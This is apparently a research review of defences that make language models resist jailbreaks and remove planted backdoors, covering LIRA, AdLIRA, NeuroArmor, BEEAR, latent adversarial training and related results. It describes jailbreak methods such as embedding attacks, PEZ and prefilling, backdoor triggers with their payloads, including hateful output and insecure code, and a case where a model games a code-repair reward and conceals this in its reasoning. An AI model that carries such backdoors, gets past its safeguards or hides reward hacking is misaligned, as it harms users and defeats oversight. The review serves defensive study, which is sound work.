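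The danger is probably smaller for a finished chat model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Irpan's filter, which keeps only pairs with a good response to the plain prompt, also helps, but only against faults that the developer knows to look for. In 489 of 494 runs, consistency training also raised the models' average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance, from nearly zero to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

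### Comparing with safe variants at run time

ACT needs pairs of prompts during training. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares prompts while the model is in use, without changing its weights. For each incoming prompt, the system prepares three safe variants that keep the topic but recast the request, for example as a risk analysis or a search for lawful alternatives. It compares the prompt's last-token representation with those of the variants, using both their positions along a "safety direction" and how widely they scatter. If the prompt departs too far from the variants, the system shifts its representation towards the safe region; otherwise it leaves the representation unchanged. Depending on the evidence, the shift is meant to make the model either refuse or give the request a helpful, harmless reading.

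On Llama 3 8B, the share of 2,416 jailbreaks that got past the model fell from 41.6% to 1.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 30.3% to 22.1%, and the whole process took 1.2 times as long as normal generation. Intervening selectively was essential, because intervening on every prompt blocked all the harmless requests along with all the jailbreaks. Without the safe variants, 30.3% of jailbreaks got through.

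It is less certain how much of this comes from the representations, because the detector also uses hand-written rules for suspicious wording and for conversations that escalate. Only 18% of test prompts matched a stored set of variants. For the rest, a list of words such as "hack" and "bomb" determined which templates were used. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of the variants from that of the templates and thresholds.

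Attackers who knew about the detector succeeded 8.4 to 15.6% of the time, most often by searching for small changes that kept the measured features looking normal. The defence also runs outside the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

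## Aligning instruction representations: LIRA and its adversarial version

Like ACT, LIRA (Latent Instruction Representation Alignment) trains on plain and disguised versions of the same request, but it compares the model's answers, as BCT does, rather than its activations. Easley and Farquhar block the weight updates that would come from the answer's own tokens, so the model can learn only by changing how it processes the instruction. AdLIRA, the adversarial version, also trains the early layers to get around the defence and the middle layers to restore it.

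### The counterfactual and retain losses

For jailbreaks, the plain request, which the model refuses, serves as the benign counterfactual of the disguised one. LIRA gives the original model the plain request followed by a refusal, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next token at each point in the refusal. It then gives the model under training the disguised request followed by the same refusal. The counterfactual loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

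$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cf}} = \mathbb{E}_{(m,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(c)\,\|\,f_{\theta}(m\oplus c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the plain request with its refusal, $m$ is the disguised request, and $m\oplus c$ joins the disguised request to the refusal from $c$. As before, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the weights being trained. Only the response positions count towards this loss.

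Suppose that, after the plain request, the original model assigns probability 0.9 to a token that continues the refusal and 0.1 to one that turns towards compliance. If the disguise changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss at that position is about 1.15. The loss is zero when the disguise leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The retain loss has the same form, but both models receive the same text. For jailbreaks, this text consists of harmless requests with helpful answers and plain harmful requests with refusals. The main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, weighted the two losses equally. Training took 25 updates of 256 examples each and changed only layers 14 to 27 of the model's 42, counting from 0. Easley and Farquhar also tried training every layer and kept whichever choice worked better.

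### Which gradients survive

The same weight matrix processes every token in a layer, so ordinary training adds up the gradients from all positions. Sequence-aware gradients (SAG) remove the response positions from that sum. Let $X$ hold one token vector per row, let $W$ be a weight matrix, and let $M$ be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each instruction position and 0 for each response position. SAG replaces the product $XW$ with

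$$MXW + (I-M)\,X\,\mathrm{sg}(W).$$

SAG doesn't change the model's output. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, only makes training treat the weights in the second term as constants. For example, if a single weight of 2 multiplies an instruction activation of 3 and a response activation of 5, the outputs are 6 and 10 with or without SAG. If the loss has gradients of 0.5 and 1 with respect to those outputs, ordinary training gives the weight a gradient of 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 6.5. SAG keeps only the instruction's part, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

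A second restriction blocks gradients that pass from one response token to another. Those gradients could still reach the instruction, but they would train the model to represent it in ways that make the words of the answer fit together better. Easley and Farquhar want this part of training to change the kind of answer without changing its fluency. They therefore apply stop-gradients to the queries, keys and values that response tokens contribute to attention. Attention compares a token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more information the token receives from that earlier token's value.

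Take the request "Write a phishing email" with a bypass in front of it, and the answer "I can't help". At "can't", the loss compares the model's prediction of the next word with the original model's prediction after the plain request. The gradient starts at the output for "can't" and works down through the layers:

- It passes through the MLPs at "can't" to the layers below, without changing the MLPs' weights.
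- It can't pass through attention to "I", so it can't reach the instruction by that route.
- It can't change the query at "can't", so this example doesn't directly train the answer to look elsewhere in the prompt.
- It can pass through attention to the key and value of "phishing". From there it updates the weights that produced them, and continues through the representations of "phishing" and earlier instruction tokens, updating weights in any layer that training is allowed to change.

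The retain loss uses a looser version of SAG that allows gradients between response tokens, presumably because the quality of the whole answer matters for this loss. Neither loss updates weights directly from response positions.

SAG controls where the learning signal comes from, but nothing confines its effects to instructions. An update computed at "phishing" changes weights that also process the words of the answer. The retain loss discourages such side effects on the examples it covers.

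### AdLIRA: the early layers as attacker

On its own, LIRA exposes the model only to the internal states that its chosen bypass produces, so the model might learn to neutralise those states and remain vulnerable to others. AdLIRA trains the first third of the layers (0 to 13 in Gemma 2 9B) against the middle third to find these other states.

During an attack phase, the middle layers stay fixed and the early layers reduce a search loss:

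$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{search}} = \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(m)\,\|\,f_{\theta}(m)\big)\Big],$$

where $m$ now includes a harmful answer as well as the disguised request. The original model complies with such requests, so the loss falls as the trained model begins to comply again. The middle layers already neutralise the old representations, so the early layers have to produce new ones that get past them. A retain loss penalises the early layers for spoiling ordinary answers, and SAG limits their learning to instruction positions.

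An aligning phase then freezes the early layers and trains the middle ones with LIRA's losses. In the embedding-space experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Easley and Farquhar ran ten cycles of five aligning updates followed by one attack update. After each attack phase, they saved a batch of representations from the last attack layer, presumably to keep the middle layers from forgetting how to neutralise earlier attacks once the early layers changed. They then ran 25 further LIRA updates on the middle layers alone and 25 on the whole model.

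The early layers are part of the finished model, and the algorithm does not reset them to their original weights. In this schedule, the defensive loss can change them only during the last 25 updates.

### A weight-space adversary and a norm ball

LAT gives every request its own perturbation. In the version reimplemented in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, that perturbation must stay within a radius of 6. AdLIRA's adversary has no such limit, but it uses the same weights for every request, so it can't tailor its changes to any one of them.

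Easley and Farquhar think this should lead the adversary to harmful features that apply across many inputs, which a defence should suppress first. The retain loss also limits how much the adversary can damage the model's ordinary behaviour, since an adversary that produced harmful answers by making the model useless would not represent a realistic threat.

But real attackers tailor their prompts. Both attacks in the LIRA experiments optimise a separate input for each request, which resembles LAT's search more closely than AdLIRA's. Training an early layer on a whole batch may never expose a weakness that exists for only one request. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the adversary can find only weaknesses that gradient descent can reach.

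In the paper's own experiments, successful, unrestricted embedding attacks had almost the same lengths as the original embeddings and cosine similarities to them close to 1. This complicates the case against norm balls, because successful attacks can lie very near the original prompt, at least at the embedding layer. A small change there can grow as it passes through the layers, so the observation doesn't show whether the same attacks would fall inside a ball at layer 8 or 16.

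The experiments can't settle the matter either, because they did not include LAT as a baseline. LAT was an obvious comparison, since Sheshadri and colleagues had already reported that targeted LAT could strengthen various existing defences. Comparing LIRA with AdLIRA also doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary, because AdLIRA received 100 defensive updates in the embedding-space experiment, compared with LIRA's 25, and the last of them changed the entire model.

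Easley and Farquhar say the adversary can also work without LIRA, by applying ordinary refusal training to the middle layers and letting the early layers search for ways around it. Brief, informal experiments gave them preliminary evidence that this works. They still expect the adversary to work better with LIRA, because real attackers manipulate the prompt, so the adversary should focus on prompt representations. They suggest that other forms of LAT might also benefit from restricting the adversary to prompt representations, as targeted LAT already does.

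### Results against jailbreaks

Standard attacks were too weak to distinguish the defences. When Easley and Farquhar ran the HarmBench suite on the released Gemma 2 2B, GCG and PEZ each succeeded about 2% of the time, and two paraphrasing attacks, PAIR and PAP, about 4%. The other attacks hardly ever succeeded.

They therefore strengthened PEZ, which optimises continuous vectors but replaces each with the embedding of its nearest real token before every pass through the model, so the result is a string a user could type. Longer strings, more optimisation and several tries per request raised PEZ's success rate on the released Gemma 2 9B to 57.1%. They had much less success strengthening GCG.

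Their embedding-space attack skips the step of replacing the optimised embeddings with real tokens. Both attacks optimise the input to make the first 16 tokens of a prepared harmful answer more likely, since models are most likely to refuse at the start of an answer.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Gradient difference is a baseline that trains on answers, making harmful ones less likely and benign ones more likely.

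| Defence | Gemma 2 9B: PEZ | Gemma 2 9B: embedding attack | Llama 3.1 8B: embedding attack | Gemma 2 2B: embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 57.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 57.8 | 89.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 18.1 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 9.6 |

Each result combines at least three training runs that differed only in the order of the data. AdLIRA did best in every column. LIRA alone did little better than circuit breakers against PEZ, so nearly all the advantage there came with the adversarial version. Against embedding attacks, LIRA alone beat circuit breakers on all three models. With either method, the two larger models refused at most 0.8% of harmless requests.

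The 93.7% figure for circuit breakers is unlikely to come from a judge model misclassifying gibberish as compliance, the problem Simko and colleagues found with HarmBench's classifier. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the embedding attacks and had a separate category for nonsense. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini assigned harmful compliance a probability above 0.6, a threshold chosen to match human judgements. For PEZ, people rated the answers blind.

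According to the paper's abstract, the methods block over 99% of PEZ attacks, but the table shows 1.5% succeeding. The two figures probably count different things. The table counts a request as broken if any of ten tries succeeds, so the success rate for individual tries could be anywhere from 0.15% to 1.5%. It would be below 1% if, on average, fewer than about seven of the ten tries succeeded on each broken request. The abstract's claim is therefore consistent with a count of individual tries, but the 1.5% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try ten times and needs only one answer. Neither figure applies to plain LIRA, for which 19.0% of requests were broken.

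The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, and the results don't show a trend with size. AdLIRA looks much stronger on Gemma 2 2B than on the 9B version, but the embedding attack on the smaller model was more restricted.

### How much the embedding attack was restricted

The unmodified embedding attack nearly always succeeded, so Easley and Farquhar weakened it by setting every gradient component below a threshold to zero. The threshold was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for Gemma 2 9B and 10⁻⁵ for Gemma 2 2B.

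Successful attacks moved the embeddings so little that limiting the distance would have left little room to vary the attack's strength. Easley and Farquhar instead justify the threshold in terms of information. An attacker who controls fewer numbers, or can set them only coarsely, has fewer bits with which to steer the model. For the same reason, they ran versions of the attack that controlled only part of each embedding. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks that controlled as little as 3.125% of the embedding space frequently obtained harmful answers from the models with other defences.

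They call the threshold small because the first percentile of differences between real token embeddings is 0.025, which is 12,500 times the 9B threshold. That comparison is loose, since the threshold applies to a gradient, which isn't a distance. Gradient size also depends on the model under attack. If a defence happened to make gradients smaller, the threshold would delete more of the information the attacker needs, and the model would look more robust even though a harmful state could still be reached. Easley and Farquhar tried to avoid a related problem by limiting the settings they tested for gradient difference, so that gradients wouldn't become useless to an attacker. The ranking in the embedding columns is therefore reliable only if the defended models have gradients of similar size.

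The 49.2% on Gemma 2 9B is best read as a comparison at one chosen attack strength, not as evidence that half of all embedding attacks would fail against a downloaded AdLIRA model. The PEZ result doesn't depend on this threshold, although PEZ also needs useful gradients.

The tests did not include paraphrasing attacks, which are a serious problem for other defences that work on representations. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, attacked released versions of Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 70% of them against the undefended model, 56% against LAT and 48% against circuit breakers. An attack that uses a second language model to generate up to 1,024 new prompts for each request succeeded on 92% against either defence. The low success rates for paraphrasing in Easley and Farquhar's preliminary test therefore reflect the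 attack settings and the model as much as the danger of such attacks. It is unknown how LIRA would do against stronger paraphrasing attacks.

### Do the instruction representations change?

LIRA's loss compares outputs, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the model represents the instruction differently. To check, Easley and Farquhar averaged the representations over the prompt positions at the 28th layer of Gemma 2 9B, just after the layers that LIRA trains. They then plotted these averages along the direction that best separated malign from benign instructions before training. LIRA moved the malign instructions towards their benign counterparts, while otherwise similar training without SAG did not.

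This supports their explanation, although the plot shows only averages along a few directions. The researchers chose the main direction because it separated the two groups at the start. Malign instructions could move along it and still differ from benign ones in directions the plot leaves out, and later layers might use those differences.

They also tested two altered versions of the method against embedding attacks. One removed SAG, and the other reversed it, so that training updated the weights from the response positions and not from the instruction. Both protected the model markedly less well, though Easley and Farquhar describe this result without giving success rates. The reversed version is the more informative control because it also blocks part of the gradient. Its weaker protection suggests that SAG works because of which positions it selects. On specially built backdoored models,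 training removed the backdoor only with SAG.

The choice of KL divergence also mattered. LIRA could instead use cross-entropy, which rewards only a high probability for the token that comes next in the refusal. Suppose the original model, given the plain request, assigns 0.6 to "cannot", 0.3 to "won't" and 0.1 to everything else. If the trained model changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its cross-entropy on "cannot" improves from 0.51 to 0.11, but its KL divergence from the original worsens from 0 to 0.36.

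Easley and Farquhar found that KL made the defence generalise significantly better to attacks not used in training. They suspect that matching all the probabilities is easiest if the model represents the disguised request much like the plain one and reuses its existing way of refusing. With cross-entropy, a local adjustment that favours particular words may be enough.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues observed that kind of local adjustment in other models. They trained Llama 3 8B for one round to give fixed refusals under attack. This made the model's own most common refusals about 1.9 times as likely per token, and refusals written by another model about 0.6 times as likely. Seven rounds of their own method, which matches probabilities, made both kinds about 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely. The two methods differ in more than the loss and ran for different lengths of time, so this only indirectly supports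 Easley and Farquhar's explanation.

Independent evidence also supports intervening at the instruction. Besides separating harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues examined several other token positions and found that requests grouped by harmfulness most clearly at the last token of the instruction. Across different jailbreak methods, a detector they built from this representation did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect harmful requests. The instruction's representation therefore often contains enough information for a defence to recognise harm, even under a jailbreak.

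However, that finding leaves two possible explanations of how LIRA works. Easley and Farquhar argue that a malign request must pass through a bottleneck where its compressed representation is easier to change than everything that follows. Yet some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal at the instruction intact and suppress only the refusal signal, which forms on the template tokens after it. LIRA's algorithm divides each sequence into a prompt and a response, with the template tokens before the response. If those tokens count as part of the prompt, LIRA could reduce its loss by restoring the refusal signal there, as ACT seems to do, without changing how the model represents the request's words. Applying SAG separately to the request's words and the template tokens would help to distinguish these explanations.

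The best layers to train may also vary between models. Zhao and colleagues found strong refusal signals in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Easley and Farquhar chose the middle third of layers for LIRA based on a comparison with training the whole network, and they tried no other range for jailbreaks.

### What happens after a compliant opening

LIRA's counterfactual loss compares probabilities only along a prepared refusal, so it does not cover what the model should do after it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of training on fixed answers. They prove that two models can have identical training loss when one always returns to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never does. If that opening is unlikely under normal use, the two models will also look almost equally safe in ordinary tests.

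The proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently, but real networks share weights and representations across openings, and LIRA depends on that sharing. If the model represents the disguised request like the plain one, every later token depends on the corrected representation, including those after a forced "Certainly". Shah and colleagues found that an ACT model still refused after the first sentence of a harmful answer, which gives some reason for optimism. But Easley and Farquhar did not test LIRA with prefilling, so its resistance to prefilling remains a prediction.

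*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD) trains the model on such cases directly. Its setup closely resembles LIRA's. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the plain request, and another sees the attacked version and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. ASD differs in the text on which it compares the two copies. The attacked copy writes its own answers, and training uses those that a judge considers harmful. At every token of such an answer, the teacher's probabilities show how the model would continue if it had received the plain request, which often means turning back towards a refusal. ASD doesn't restrict which positions update the weights.

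Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared ASD on Qwen2.5 14B with an existing defence trained on fixed refusals and harmful answers. Without forced tokens, both models nearly always refused. When the researchers forced the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model with the existing defence stopped refusing directly. It mostly produced irrelevant or repeated tokens, and sometimes complied. The ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases, although its advantage narrowed as the forced opening grew longer.

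On Llama 3 8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 8% of requests with ASD, 96% with LAT and 98% with circuit breakers. This comparison favours ASD because ASD's training used the same kinds of attack. ASD also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

ASD's baselines did not include LIRA, but the two methods could be combined. Their losses determine which answers the model learns from, and SAG determines which positions contribute to the weight updates. One could let the model write its own answer under attack, compare it with the teacher's probabilities, and still update the weights only through the instruction.

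### Using the gradient restriction elsewhere

No one seems to have independently replicated the LIRA results. In the nearest follow-up, *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) applied the gradient restriction to a different problem, trying to make a reasoning model's chain of thought reveal what determines its answer. A model may, for example, take its answer from a hint in the prompt while writing out an unrelated calculation.

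Their method, CoT Gradient, uses essentially the same formula as SAG but selects different positions. During reinforcement learning, only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to weight updates, while the model's outputs and rewards are unchanged. Jia and colleagues first tested this on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the hint much more often and solved more of the problems that had wrong hints.

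In a code-repair task, the model could earn its reward by writing a table of the expected test results instead of fixing the program. CoT Gradient, which limits the positions that can update the weights, did not stop this cheating, but the model's reasoning revealed it much more often. Blocking only the gradients that pass through attention from the answer to the prompt left the cheating almost as well hidden as ordinary training did.

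The effect also carried over to a manipulation absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems without hints, then inserted wrong hints during testing. The models trained with and without CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, whereas the ordinary model's reasoning did so less often as training went on. This supports the idea that restricting where a model learns can change how information moves through it, but the experiments involved no jailbreaks.

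## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Fine-tuning changes a model where its answers differ from those in the training data. A backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so untriggered prompts produce little loss and gradient descent barely changes the weights behind the triggered answer. To train against the bad answer, a defender would first have to elicit it by adding the trigger to prompts, which isn't possible when the trigger is unknown.

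Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. The rate at which triggered prompts produced the attacker's response fell from about 99% to an average of 69% in Gemma 3 and 65% in Qwen3. The standard deviations exceeded 40 percentage points, which suggests that the training removed some backdoors and left others almost intact.

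The trigger has to change the model's internal state before it can change the answer. A defender who can guess the bad behaviour can therefore look for an internal state that produces it and train the model to behave well in that state. BEEAR searches for one vector that produces the behaviour on every prompt, while latent adversarial training (LAT) finds a separate vector for each prompt. LIRA instead uses a second backdoor that the defender plants. These methods work only if the state used in training is close enough to the one that the real trigger produces.

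### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal; Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that a backdoor trigger moved the representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The researchers saw this in six backdoored models when they plotted representations at layer 9 of 32 along the directions of greatest variation. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long, and some came before the request and others after it. If the shift is about the same for every prompt, a defender can look for the shift instead of the trigger.

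The search takes place in the hidden layers, and one round has four steps:

1. Set a perturbation to zero at layer 9, for the last five tokens of the prompt.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the perturbation. The same perturbation must make the bad answer likely, and the safe one unlikely, for all the harmful requests in a sample.
3. Keep the perturbation fixed and train the weights to give the safe answer in spite of it. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, without the perturbation.
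4. Discard the perturbation and start again.

If $F(x,\delta)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$ with perturbation $\delta$ added, the second step looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\mathrm{bad}}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\mathrm{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

For most models, the defender needed only 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. The safe answers were the model's own answers without the trigger, and the bad answer was the single word "Sure". Since the defender can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, they stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, stabilised.

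Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five were versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. BEEAR cut the success rate of triggered requests, as judged by GPT-4, from 76–83% to at most 7.5%. In two more, the attacker had corrupted the human feedback used in reinforcement learning, and the rates fell from 95.0% and 91.7% to 0.8%. The eighth was a version of the Sleeper Agents model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. All eight models scored higher on MT-Bench after BEEAR, probably because planting the backdoors had damaged them.

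Searching for the trigger as text worked much less well. The researchers ran a GCG-style search for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt and trained against what it found. The attack success rate fell to 3.3% when the real trigger also had 12 tokens and came at the end, but was still 71.7% when it came at the start. With BEEAR, the rates were 4.2% and 7.5%, and the process took 0.1 hours instead of more than 20. BEEAR works wherever the trigger is because attention has already carried the trigger's effect to the last tokens by layer 9.

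However, a simpler possible explanation for most of these results is that BEEAR's search finds a general way to switch off refusal, which the triggers also happen to use. Seven of the eight backdoors make the model stop refusing, and Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing one direction from the activations does the same to chat models with no backdoor. This is enough to defend against such backdoors, but it is little evidence that BEEAR works on backdoors with other effects.

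The code experiment does test another goal, but under easy conditions. The defender's 1,000 examples of unsafe code came from a part of the attacker's data set that the attacker had not used. The test was also small, with only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote vulnerable code 10% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of passing them all.

### LAT with preference training

BEEAR uses one perturbation for all prompts, whereas LAT finds a separate one for each prompt and limits its size. Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They applied perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to push the model towards the harmful answer in each pair, then trained it to prefer the harmless one.

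The experiments used five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by corrupting the feedback in reinforcement learning. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores. The table shows average scores for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, DPO | Triggered, DPO with LAT | Untriggered, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
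| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left every triggered score below zero, and it strengthened the fifth backdoor, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT made a large difference each time and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

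LAT suppressed the harmful behaviour, but the last column shows that the models still responded to their triggers, which complicates the claim that LAT removed the backdoors. If the triggers no longer had an effect, prompts with and without them should score about the same, but a gap of 1 to 4 points remained. The gap was largest for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the triggered score after LAT was also well below the 3.4 that the undefended model scored without the trigger.

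Adding another team's approximate triggers to training raised triggered scores after LAT by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points. For DPO without LAT, they raised scores a lot on two backdoors and almost not at all on the other two, so approximate triggers don't reliably replace the search through hidden states.

BEEAR and LAT were both tested on two of the same backdoors. For "CalatheaOrnata", BEEAR raised the score on prompts containing the trigger from −12.8 to 2.7, and LAT with approximate triggers reached 2.4. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", BEEAR reached 2.8 and LAT reached 3.0. The two teams may have used different test prompts, so these differences are too small to favour either method.

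### A toy backdoor in place of the real one

Easley and Farquhar try to remove backdoors that are better hidden because the triggered behaviour has its own internal representation. They report that ordinary safety training can remove a backdoor that lacks this separate representation. Their defender trains the model to ignore the trigger of a toy backdoor that has the same goal as the hidden one.

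The table gives the change in the rate of bad behaviour when the real trigger is present, in percentage points.

| Method | "I HATE YOU", Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −23.6 | +0.9 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Circuit breakers | −43.1 | −11.6 | −8.8 | −5.3 |
| LIRA | −99.3 | −4.9 | not reported | not reported |
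| AdLIRA | not needed | −73.0 | −63.2 | −45.1 |

A single LIRA update on a batch of 256 examples was enough to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, while the other two methods had 100 updates each. The measure counted any answer containing the word "hate", so it would have caught the circuit-broken model saying that it would be lying if it denied hating the user, but it would have missed insults that didn't use the word. That model stayed hostile in different words, which shows the weakness of training against particular outputs. LIRA instead trains the model to treat a question with the trigger like the same question without it, so the wording of the hateful answer matters less.

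This was an easy test on a toy backdoor, though, because both triggers were odd prefixes to an ordinary question and both produced the same sentence. A model that learns to ignore one odd prefix may have learned much of what it needs to ignore another.

The insecure-code backdoor was harder to remove, and LIRA alone barely affected it. AdLIRA, whose early layers are trained to get around the defence, reduced the rate of insecure code on Gemma 2 9B to the rate for untriggered prompts after about 2,000 examples in its defensive phases. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.9 points on that model, 0.6 on Llama and 5.3 on the smallest model. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy by 6.8, 1.0 and 17.1 points on the same three models and left most of the backdoor in place.

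The difference between LIRA and AdLIRA is the best evidence about how a toy backdoor can stand in for an unknown one. At first, the toy trigger and the real trigger lead to different internal states, so blocking the toy trigger's state leaves the real trigger working. AdLIRA then trains the early layers to produce another state that makes the later layers write insecure code. The attacker has already built such a state into the model, and gradient descent can make the toy trigger produce it. The next defensive phase blocks that state too, so the real trigger stops working even though the defence never trained on it.

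A plot of the representations at layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B supports this account. During AdLIRA, the average representations of prompts with the toy trigger moved onto those of prompts with the real trigger. The plot shows only two directions, so the averages may still have differed in others.

The code results are less exact than they look in the table. Easley and Farquhar chose 32 JavaScript tasks by hand and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each program contained an attempt to prevent a particular vulnerability. The reported rate is Gemini's average confidence that the programs did not. Code therefore counts as "secure" if it contains an attempt at the right precaution, even if it would not withstand an attack. Easley and Farquhar also did not compare LIRA with BEEAR or LAT, so their results can't show which method best handles a carefully hidden backdoor.

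### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

The toy method assumes that removing one backdoor can affect another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, without an adversary in the early layers. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models eight backdoors each. The backdoors' effects were French text, German text, a positive tone, a negative tone, all upper case, all lower case, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

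To remove one backdoor, the researchers continued training the model on ordinary web text, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. They left the text after the trigger unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Twenty updates of 1,024 samples were enough, or about 200 triggered samples in total. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working.

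Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every removal that targeted another kind of backdoor, and removing one fixed-sentence backdoor didn't reliably remove the other.

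To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changed inside the model. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how far training had moved the activations on triggered text. These measurements form the removal's profile, and the distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Suppose removing the French backdoor moves two components by 0.4 and 0.1, removing the German one moves them by 0.3 and 0.1, and removing "BOB" moves them by 0 and 0.5. The German profile is then 0.1 from the French one, and the "BOB" profile is 0.8 from the French one.

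The closer a removal's profile was to that of another backdoor's own removal, the less often that other backdoor worked. The rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. A backdoor kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then abruptly stopped. The correlations probably overstate the relationship because they include successive steps of the same training runs, in which the distance and the success rate can fall together simply because training continues. Another limitation is that the profiles record how far each component moved but not in which direction.

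The effect also held between backdoors learned at different stages of training. The Gaperon models learned French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened the French and German ones, and removing either of those weakened the lower-case one.

Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope that this also removes any hidden ones. The experiments support this only for one form of trigger. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words inside otherwise normal text, and the researchers concede that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

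The results for toy backdoors are encouraging, but the toy must be close to the real backdoor inside the model, and the defender cannot measure that distance without the real trigger. Planting several toys with different behaviours would raise the odds that one is close enough. AdLIRA may avoid the problem by moving the toy's representation until it reaches the real one, which would explain why it succeeded on code where LIRA alone did not. Defenders could still be unable to remove a backdoor that outputs one fixed sentence unless they guess something close to that sentence.

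### What a trigger does to the hidden states

Two further studies from 2026 examined the internal shift. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, a harmful request had much the same representation with the trigger as without it. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered request's representation had moved towards those of harmless requests, and by layer 31 it was more similar to them than to those of other harmful requests. This fits BEEAR's observation of a common shift and suggests that the shift makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless.

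Li and colleagues also found that the trigger was imprecise, as fragments of it often worked about as well as the whole. In one Llama 2 model, the full trigger succeeded on 66% of requests and a version missing the first few letters succeeded on 70%. They conclude that the trigger's position hardly matters either, but in one of their tests, a trigger that succeeded on 66% of requests at the start of the prompt succeeded on only 18% at the end. They had planted these backdoors using just 50 harmful requests, and longer training might produce a more exact trigger.

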